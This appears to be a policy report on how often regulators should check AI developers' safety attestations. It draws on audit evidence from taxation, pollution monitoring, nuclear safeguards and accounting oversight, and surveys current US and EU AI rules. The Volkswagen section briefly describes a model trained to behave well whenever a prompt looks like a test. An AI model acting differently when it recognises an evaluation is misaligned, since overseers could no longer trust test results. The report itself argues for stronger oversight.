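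Companies in Uruguay responded differently, paying more tax after receiving letters about audits but hardly reacting to the audit probability the letters stated. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues sent letters with varying information about audits to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, which together paid more than $200 million a year in tax. They used tax records to measure what the firms paid and a survey to learn what they believed. They conclude that the letters frightened firms into neglecting the odds, much as a scarecrow frightens birds.

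The results may differ because one of the Danish letters promised an audit, and certainty is easier to understand than a change from one modest probability to another. The Uruguayan result suggests that a verifier can deter some falsification just by reminding developers that it carries out checks. Relying on this for long would be risky, because a developer that deals with the same verifier every year will learn whether the threat is real.

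### How long the effect of an audit lasts

Researchers isolate the effect of having been audited by comparing people the tax office audited at random with similar people it did not audit. In Denmark, the audits increased self-reported income the following year. In Britain, Advani and colleagues found that people reported more tax for five years after an audit. This change in behaviour produced 60% to 65% of the total revenue from the audits, or another £1.50 to £1.86 for each pound that auditors collected directly.

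People with errors in their returns changed their behaviour after the audit, while the others continued much as before, so there was little sign of the fall in honesty that Mittone and others saw after audits in the laboratory. IFS, a British research institute, reports that 36% of the taxpayers in an earlier set of these random audits had underpaid, by an average of £2,320.

The effect lasted longer for stable sources of income, probably because an audit gives the tax office an accurate figure, and reporting much less the next year would look suspicious. That figure remains a useful comparison for years if a rental income hardly changes, but it is a poor guide to the next year's profit in a volatile business. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from 2006 to 2009. People with volatile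 incomes soon went back to their old behaviour, and the effect was short-lived where no third party reported the income. Sophisticated taxpayers responded less than others.

*The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, an Italian study that reviews this research, notes that over three years, audits in the United States increased reported wages by 0.4% on average and reported self-employment income by 7.5%.

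Safety test results resemble volatile income because a developer that releases a new model every few months can attribute almost any change in them to the new model. A check of last year's tests therefore soon stops being a useful benchmark. Security controls change more slowly, so a thorough check of them may have a longer effect. A verifier could make checks of safety tests effective for longer by requiring the developer to run some of the same tests on every model and keep the old models available for comparison.

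There is much less evidence on companies, and it is not encouraging. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, combined IRS records with companies' financial statements. After an audit, companies gradually became more aggressive in avoiding tax for a few years, then cut back sharply. They show that this pattern fits companies revising their estimate of audit risk. A company that has just been audited may reasonably expect a quiet period, then become more careful when the next audit seems due.

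Such a company is responding sensibly by becoming more aggressive if the tax office really does leave companies alone for a while, whereas the students in Trento were making the gambler's mistake. Checking AI developers at a constant random rate would remove the quiet period, provided that they believe the rate is constant.

This evidence is weaker than the trials on individuals, because the IRS does not usually choose companies at random and may audit those that are already becoming more aggressive in their tax planning. The long-run result also changed between versions of the research. A preliminary draft, *The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2012), found that audited companies stayed more aggressive than before, with effective tax rates about 14% lower. Aggressive tax planning is also often legal, unlike forging a safety record.

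In another study of corporate audits, Aqostini and colleagues found that companies reported more taxable income after an audit, mainly because they declared more sales. The effect was no longer statistically significant two and three years later. The two studies disagree about what companies do straight after an audit, but neither provides evidence that one check will keep a company honest for five years.

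### Village roads and certain audits

In a randomized trial, Olken (2007), *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money, typically around $8,900 per village. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

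Olken needed a measure of theft that did not depend on the auditors. After each road was finished, engineers dug ten holes in it to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what the road had actually cost, and counted the difference between that and the village's reported spending as missing money. Since some material is lost even in honest construction, his team also built four short test roads to measure how much loss to allow for.

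About 28% of spending on the roads was missing in the ordinary villages, compared with 19% in those certain to be audited. Averaged across several methods of calculation, the reduction was about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 for a typical project. Villages seem to have achieved this by spending more on materials and labour rather than by claiming less, although the separate estimates of spending and claims were imprecise.

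The engineers finished measuring the roads before the final audits. One village in each subdistrict had already been audited during construction, to show that the threat was real, but the results in these villages did not differ significantly from those in villages still awaiting an audit. The reduction therefore seems to have been caused by the expectation of an audit rather than by any correction by auditors.

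A lot of money was still missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors' work had some value, since villages they gave better administrative scores also had less missing money. They reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most problems were procedural, such as missing receipts or an improper tender, which are suspicious but do not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare anyway. The threat of an audit worked best where the village head faced an election within two years and had more to lose from a bad report. Missing spending in those villages fell to about 6%.

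How much a check deters the fictional developer depends on the proof it produces. Suppose the verifier checks every attestation and notices a forgery 65% of the time, but can prove that it was deliberate in only one in ten of those cases. The probability of a sanction is then 6.5%, barely above the 6.25% needed to deter the developer with a $600 million sanction. More checks can't raise this probability, because the verifier already checks everything. It needs better evidence, such as sealed logs that show who changed a record and when.

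Some corruption may also have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road, and relatives of village officials eight points more likely, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Olken cautions that relatives may have been more trustworthy workers. Still, a verifier that always checks the same kinds of record should expect some cheating to move to records it doesn't check.

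Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the spending. Staff distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some villages added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40% in villages that received only invitations, but total missing spending hardly changed. The invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points, apparently because workers came to defend their own pay. Nobody had the same personal reason to protect the spending on gravel. This suggests that whistleblowing channels at AI companies will work better for problems that hurt particular employees or customers than for risks spread over the whole public.

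### More inspections and better-aimed ones

Doubling the inspection rate for a random group of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat raised compliance only slightly, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They worked with the environmental regulator, which also had to assign the extra inspections at random. Inspectors cited more than twice as many plants for breaking pollution standards, but they were no more likely to find extreme polluters.

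The likely reason is that the regulator already had some idea which plants polluted the most. When it chose where to send inspectors, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. Random inspections mostly reached plants that had little to clean up or whose violations were too small to bring a serious penalty.

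The Gujarat estimate measures how much pollution an extra inspection prevents when the regulator already targets the worst plants, and even this regulator had poor information about which plants those were. A verifier of safety attestations may have worse information, particularly about a developer that forges its records to look ordinary, so a minimum rate of random checks should still come first. The Gujarat result suggests spending the rest of the budget on attestations that look suspicious or would do the most harm if false.

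It matters whether people can predict where checks will happen, as well as when. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in Rajasthan of two ways to place police checkpoints for drunk drivers. The trial covered 183 police stations in 11 districts, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Some stations kept their checkpoint at the best single location, while others rotated it among three. The researchers also randomly varied the intensity of the crackdown.

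Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25% over the two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, even though they stood where police expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Drivers learned where the checkpoints were and adjusted. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that the best policy would place half of the checks on roads that initially had less drunk driving.

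A verifier that always examines the tests for biological weapons, because they matter most, would be like a police station with one fixed checkpoint. The developer would keep those records in perfect order and take its risks elsewhere. Unlike a driver who takes another road, the developer cannot move a failed weapons test to a different part of its records, but it can decide which tests to run carefully and which to skimp on.

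### Paying and checking the auditors

Private auditors do many checks, and they may have their own reasons to lie. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a reform of private auditing in Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator.

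Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and few people checked the auditors' work, although the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

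The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. For a random half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
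3. Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20% of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the auditor's measurements. Auditors knew the 20% figure but not which visits the engineers would repeat. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

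Near the end of the second year, engineers also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as above the limit for particles, while back-checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The reform reduced this share by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. Better pay and monitoring therefore changed what the same auditors did, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

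Six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that plants with reformed audits had also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. The regulator's penalties explain this, because accurate audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit.

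The four changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, and did not jump elsewhere. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, presumably because they thought back-checks might happen there too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors would probably take the higher pay and not audit any better, and back-checks are weak if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win clients.

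Because an auditor makes many visits, even a 20% rate makes it likely that some will be back-checked. If back-checks fall on visits independently, an auditor who invents the readings for ten visits has an 89% chance of at least one back-check among them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300.

AI verifiers could copy most of this. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests on a stored copy of the same model, so the developer couldn't blame any difference on an update. Tests whose results vary between runs would need a tolerance set in advance. Regulators could also look for results that cluster just below a risk threshold, which was an obvious warning sign in Gujarat before anyone did a back-check.

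Bribes would be a bigger problem. Suppose an auditor would lose a $2 million contract if caught approving a false attestation, and back-checkers repeat 20% of audits and recognise a false one 65% of the time. The chance of getting caught is 13%, so a false approval costs the auditor an average of $260,000. The fictional developer, which stands to gain $40 million, could offer a bribe larger than that. Back-checks should therefore also lead to sanctions against the developer. A 13% chance of losing $600 million is enough to deter it, even if the auditor takes bribes.

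The trial lasted only two years, and its researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. A regulator could reduce this risk by replacing the back-checkers regularly and occasionally giving them a model with a known fault.

### From thousands of taxpayers to a few developers

Average effects from large populations are a poor guide to how often AI safety attestations should be checked. A tax office that cuts evasion by a third has done well even if many people still cheat, but a verifier watching six developers may be unable to accept even one false attestation about a dangerous model. Averages also don't show how the most determined cheat will respond.

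The differences between groups of taxpayers may be more useful. High earners in Minnesota reported less after a threat, and sophisticated taxpayers in the United States reacted less to audits. Large companies can also dispute what tax authorities find. *Check Your Attitude* (Judd, McGuire and colleagues, 2025) examines public companies that openly disagree with tax authorities in their financial filings or say they will go to court. An AI developer with good lawyers might similarly contest every finding, so the verifier needs evidence that will stand up in court and a budget for defending it.

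Having only a few developers to check does make thorough checks affordable. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) report that in the United States a face-to-face tax audit costs $6,418 on average and an audit by letter only $564. A tax office with millions of taxpayers has to audit many of them by letter. If a thorough check of a safety attestation costs $1 million, as assumed earlier, checking one important attestation from each of six developers would cost $6 million a year, far less than the $40 million a single developer might gain from one lie.

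*Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds* (DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari, 2025) describes an American rule that requires corporations with at least $10 million in assets to file a form reconciling the income in their financial accounts with the income on their tax return. A regulator could likewise require a developer to explain any difference between its safety attestations and what it tells investors, insurers and large customers. This would make it harder for the developer to keep a lie consistent, but the regulator would still need information from third parties, because the developer writes all of these documents.

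The Gujarat reform would need some adjustment for AI audits. Only a few organisations can audit the most advanced AI models, so random assignment would often pick the same one, and each would need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that this has not been enough to keep reporting reliable in the United States.

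Regulators will also find it hard to run such experiments on developers. If a regulator checked three of six developers at random, and all three unchecked developers falsified while none of the checked ones did, that result would still have a 1 in 20 chance of arising by luck. Randomising across hundreds of individual attestations would provide more data, but the same managers sign many of them, and a check on one may make them more careful with the rest. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts to avoid similar spillover between villages. The spillover helps a verifier because it deters falsification even in attestations that nobody has checked, but it would make the measured benefit of a check smaller than the true benefit.

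## What existing inspection regimes show

Few regulators run trials of their own inspections. Most choose a schedule, keep it for years and record what the inspectors find. These records cover many more years and sites than any trial, but they are harder to interpret, because the inspected parties often knew the schedule and the inspectors never found everything.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

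US counties have to keep airborne particles below federal limits, and more than 1,200 sites monitor compliance. Many sites take measurements only one day in six, because staff have to collect each filter and send it to a laboratory. The EPA publishes each year's sampling dates in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to test whether the air is dirtier on the five days in six when monitors are off. The satellite passes over each morning, whether or not the monitor is running, and measures how much sunlight the particles block. Across 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution did not differ noticeably among the five unmonitored days.

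Traffic patterns cannot explain the gap, because a six-day cycle moves through all the days of the week. Adjusting for the weather made no difference. There was no gap at sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants. Those monitors mostly follow the same six-day calendar, but their pollutants have no legal limit to enforce. At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor operated and disappeared afterwards. Coincidence is unlikely to explain all of these results. The size of the gap is less certain, because the satellite measures the whole column of air at about 10:30 in the morning rather than the air people breathe over a day.

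The gap was largest when lower readings would most help a county meet the annual fine-particle limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It was more than 7% when the previous month's level exceeded that limit, and there was no gap when the air had recently been clean. If a 7% gap lasted all year, the monitors would understate a county's average by about 5.5%, so a true average of 15.8 would appear as 14.9 and the county would pass.

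Local governments probably helped cause this gap. They face penalties if a county fails, and they see the recent readings. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a public pollution warning, which asks people to drive less, on a monitored day. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood-product factories, which run at about 60% of capacity and can easily move production to another day. The yearly average can therefore be wrong even if every reading is correct. The same could happen if an AI developer reported how well its filters worked on test days it knew in advance.

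At sites that measured pollution one day in three, the gap between monitored and unmonitored days was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant. Perhaps cutting pollution twice as often as under a one-in-six-day schedule costs too much. Known inspection dates may therefore do less damage when the inspected party has to pay to prepare for each one. However, the EPA did not assign the schedules at random, and Zou still found that pollution responded to the schedule at one-in-three sites far from any daily monitor.

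More frequent measurement can also cost less than expected. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run every day, so six times as many readings cost only about twice as much. Continuous logging may likewise cost little more than occasional checks for safety claims about something that runs all the time, such as a filter. Random dates would be another solution, but Zou notes that staff need to know when to visit a site, and a list of random dates drawn up in January might leak to local polluters.

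The people who run a monitor can also turn it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether shutdowns coincided with local pollution alerts at more than 1,300 US monitors. They found clusters of monitors with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. Regulators could remove the advantage of a shutdown by counting a missing reading as a bad one, as election auditors do with missing ballots.

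### A test that cars could recognise

Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that recognised the official laboratory test, which followed a published procedure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, so the cars passed. In 2014, Gregory Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University reported emissions they had measured by fitting portable equipment to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Some of the cars emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015.

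A single test of a different kind was more useful than running the laboratory test more often, which would not have helped because the software could recognise that test every time.

An AI developer could similarly train a model to behave well on public test questions, or whenever a prompt looks like a test. A verifier should therefore spend part of its budget on tests the developer has never seen, and run them on the product customers use.

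### Nuclear inspections and the time needed to do harm

The earlier deterrence calculations derive a checking rate from gains and sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) instead starts from how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its inspectors try to detect a diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use, within roughly that time. The conversion times below are from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the detection goals are from the 2001 edition.

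| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that the state has already built the factories and practised with substitute materials. Even so, the one-month detection goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days allowed for converting metal. A state could therefore finish the parts before the next monthly inspection, though it would still have to assemble the bomb. The agency can accept longer detection times where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, and it now writes a separate plan for each state.

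This approach can require many more checks than deterrence does. With a $600 million sanction and a gain of $40 million a year, one random check every ten years is enough to deter the fictional developer from switching off a filter. But if criminals could exploit the missing filter within three months, the verifier needs to check at least four times a year, because deterrence may fail or the filter may break by accident. Anthropic's filters were missing from its contractor platforms for about a year, and a monthly test could have exposed the fault in about a month. A verifier should use the higher of the two rates.

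A detection deadline also changes how the verifier should choose its inspection dates. Checks at a constant random rate averaging one a month leave a 37% chance of no check in any given month. If the verifier instead picks one random day in each half of the month, the gap between checks is always less than a month. The developer would then know after an early visit that no check was coming for up to two weeks, which seems acceptable if a violation takes longer than that to do harm.

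For each visit, the IAEA decides how many containers to measure with this formula, rounding up:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, and β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion. D is the smallest number of containers a state would have to empty to get enough material for a bomb, which the agency takes to be 8 kilograms of plutonium. The formula is the earlier shortcut for the chance of a hit, solved for the sample size.

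Suppose a store has 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, so D is 4. The agency commonly aims for a detection probability of 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the situation. Inspectors have to measure 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 44 containers, for 90%, 16 for 50% and 6 for 20%. By the same formula, an inspector would have to check 206 of the fictional developer's 1,000 records to have a 90% chance of drawing at least one of the ten false ones.

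The state could take 10% from each of 40 containers instead of emptying four. D is then 40, and inspectors need to choose only six containers for a 90% chance of including one with missing material. But an instrument that only shows whether a container is full or empty would not detect the loss. Inspectors therefore use quick measurements on many containers and precise ones on a few. A verifier of AI records could likewise run a quick automated check for invented transcripts on a large sample and a slow review for slightly altered scores on a small one.

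Even the 20% level is enough to deter a state that would lose, if caught, at least four times what it hoped to gain. Nobody can calculate that ratio for a nuclear weapon, and the IAEA describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable".

Some inspections are random and at short notice. A fuel factory continually submits its operating data to an electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive on a random date to compare the data with what is in the factory. The operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them, so a few visits can cover all the material that passes through the factory. Short notice also makes it harder to borrow material from another factory to fill a gap during the inspection. For routine inspections, the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice for the most sensitive materials and a week for others.

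An AI developer could submit sealed records daily in the same way, but the verifier would have to arrive before the developer had time to alter the systems the records describe.

All of this applies to material that a state has declared. The IAEA had to widen its methods in the 1990s after some states were found to have nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Inspectors now also wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the dust for traces of uranium and plutonium, which can reveal unrecorded work. For an AI developer, power use and cloud bills may be the nearest equivalent.

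### Audit firms inspected every year or every three years

American public companies hire private firms to audit their accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those firms. It annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies and usually inspects the others once every three years, according to its *Basics of Inspections*. Inspectors choose some of the audits they review based on risk and the rest at random.

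*The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compares small and midsize audit firms inspected every year with those inspected every three years. Clients of the firms inspected yearly had better audits and paid higher fees. The result held when the researchers matched similar clients and when they looked at firms that had moved from the three-year schedule to the yearly one. This is some evidence that frequency matters, but a firm moves to the yearly schedule because it has gained clients, and it may have hired better staff at the same time.

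Comparing deficiency rates across inspection schedules can be misleading, as the PCAOB's own results show. The PCAOB calls a deficiency serious when the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed the audit report. In the 2024 inspections, the rate was 20% at the four largest firms, which are inspected every year. Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* reports that, among firms inspected every three years, the rate was 26% for members of global networks and 61% for the rest. Since both groups have the same schedule, something else, perhaps training or money, must account for the 35-point difference. The inspected audits are also not a representative sample, according to the PCAOB's *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data*.

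Auditors may also work harder when they expect an inspection. *The impact of the PCAOB triennial inspection process* (2021) suggests that firms on the three-year schedule do better audits in inspection years than in the years between, even though the PCAOB may review any audit from the three-year period. Large audit firms' internal inspections provide direct evidence of this behaviour. Aobdia and Petacchi's *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* found that partners could predict when an inspection would come and which of their audits would be chosen, and that their teams then concentrated on that audit.

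The PCAOB came close to abolition in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated it, but the Senate removed the provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. In June 2026, the new chair outlined plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The PCAOB was still operating in November 2026, when it created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

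Meanwhile, the largest firms' deficiency rate fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). At Ernst & Young, it fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, but either better audits or more lenient inspectors could have produced these figures. If inspectors had reported only two of every five deficiencies they would have reported a year earlier, the rate would have fallen from 20% to 8% with no change in the audits.

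A CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that the inspections were lenient, partly because the PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but nothing about this much larger one. The post describes this as speculation, since the law keeps the inspection process secret. The firms had also been improving for some time, so part of the fall is probably real.

Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that this body would need a protected budget and should publish how it selects and grades audits, so that outsiders can tell whether a change in results comes from the audits or the grading.

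### Certificates with a three-year life

Many companies hold certificates showing that they manage quality or information security according to an international standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. The usual cycle lasts three years. A certification body audits the company before issuing the certificate, makes a surveillance visit at least once a year, and does another full audit before renewing it. The surveillance visits need not cover the whole management system. The company normally chooses and pays the certification body, and they agree the dates of planned visits in advance.

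This schedule combines several features that worked badly elsewhere. The company knows when the auditor will come, as the US counties do, and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform. The cycle is also three years for both slow-moving businesses and those that could do serious harm within weeks, whereas nuclear inspectors adjust their schedule to the material.

A yearly visit may still be adequate for checking things that change slowly, such as who is responsible for approving a release, but it is a poor way to verify a claim about a particular model. A developer that releases a model every four months would release nine during the life of one certificate, and several might be released and withdrawn between visits. A certificate also concerns the company's procedures, so it can be valid even when a test result is forged.

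Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth reviews of governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The certificate cycle would suit the periodic reviews, preferably with some visits at short notice.

### Fraud that nobody finds

Comparing inspection regimes across industries can suggest how to organise inspections, but it can't reliably show how often to check. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compare nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity, and state that their case studies do not directly measure effectiveness or establish causation. Dangerous industries tend to have stricter inspections, so a simple comparison could make strict inspections look harmful.

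The EPA's monitoring calendar is unrelated to the weather or the economy, so comparing monitored and unmonitored days comes close to an experiment. Comparing audit firms on different inspection schedules provides weaker evidence, because a firm's size determines its schedule. It might be better to compare firms with slightly more and slightly fewer than 100 clients, the threshold for yearly inspections, although a firm could turn away a client to stay below it.

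Undetected fraud is a problem that even a perfect comparison group would not solve. Inspection records show only the violations that inspectors found:

recorded falsification rate = true falsification rate × detection probability

Suppose developers file 1,000 attestations in each of two countries. In the first, 100 are false and the verifier finds 10% of them. In the second, 20 are false and the verifier finds 50%. Both verifiers report ten cases, although the first country has five times as much falsification.

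The same problem can make a successful policy look like a failure. If the first verifier doubles its detection probability to 20% and false attestations fall from 100 to 70, it will report 14 cases instead of 10. Someone who saw only the reported cases might conclude that falsification had risen by 40% when it had fallen by 30%. Cutting the inspection budget could likewise make falsification appear to fall when it had risen.

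The recorded cases of fraud are also the ones that were easiest to find. Before 2014, a study of official emissions tests would have counted Volkswagen's diesel cars as compliant. A verifier that learns to recognise fraud from its own past cases may therefore get better at catching only clumsy forgers.

The best remedy is a measurement that the inspected party did not know about or could not influence, such as the satellite readings, the road tests or Olken's core samples from village roads. Even these can miss something, since a satellite reading taken in the morning would not detect emissions that a factory had moved to the night.

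Where no such measurement exists, two teams can check the same records without seeing each other's results. Suppose one team finds 12 false records and the other finds ten, with four on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's cases, so its ten are probably about a third of all the false records, which suggests a total of 30. The teams found 18 between them, so both missed about 12. The true total is probably higher, because a forgery that fools one team is more likely than average to fool the other.

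## Rates, triggers and penalties in current AI rules

As of December 2026, the main rules for advanced AI models specify when developers must make safety statements, but few specify how often anyone must check them. The table compares three US state laws, the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice (a voluntary way for developers to show they comply), and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026.

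| Rule | What developers attest to | When they must make a new statement | Scheduled outside checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, risk assessments, incidents | With each new or substantially modified model; every three months on internal use; within 15 days of discovering an incident | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same, but within 72 hours for incidents | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
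| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | Yearly third-party audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | With each new model; every six months for the most capable models; within 2 to 15 days for serious incidents | None at a fixed rate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
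| White House Accord | Internal safety controls | No schedule | External audit with no completion date | None |

### Regular statements, few regular checks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) are nearly identical in structure. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the same template.

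The three-month deadline in the table is for reporting, not checking. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its own models internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office has to review incident reports, but the law doesn't require anyone to compare the summaries with the developer's records. A new model also triggers another statement, but the law doesn't require anyone to check that statement either.

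New York's law also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could renew it accurately while falsifying its safety tests.

Without scheduled checks, detection depends mainly on insiders. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and requires large developers to let them report problems anonymously within the company. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York dropped both whistleblower protections and third-party audits from the final RAISE Act. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits, but only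 from 2030, to give the AI audit industry time to grow.

Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption protects many honest errors but does not cover sincere but careless statements, so the attorney general does not have to prove that the developer lied.

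Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill from May, would require them in New York, in a form close to re-verification. Every year, a third party would compare the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk with its own findings. It would see unredacted documents, judge whether the developer's redactions were justified, and identify where the framework was too vague to assess. This last task matters because developers write their own frameworks, and a vague one is hard to violate.

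The European rules give the regulator more power to check. Under the Code of Practice, developers report to the European Commission's AI Office on each model that poses systemic risks. They update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and uses have not changed. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to withdraw it, and fine a developer for supplying misleading information. It has not committed to a checking rate, so it can skip a check when it expects to find nothing.

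Under the Accord, companies set up internal controls, a team to test them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. By 31 January 2027, they will set minimum standards for their controls and aim to hold a first board review of compliance. But Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

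### Pre-emption and enforcement

Federal law could override the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed the *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which the National Law Review describes as targeting state AI regulation. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act a few days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the White House's later legislative framework (2026) was still a proposal in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have essentially created a national framework.

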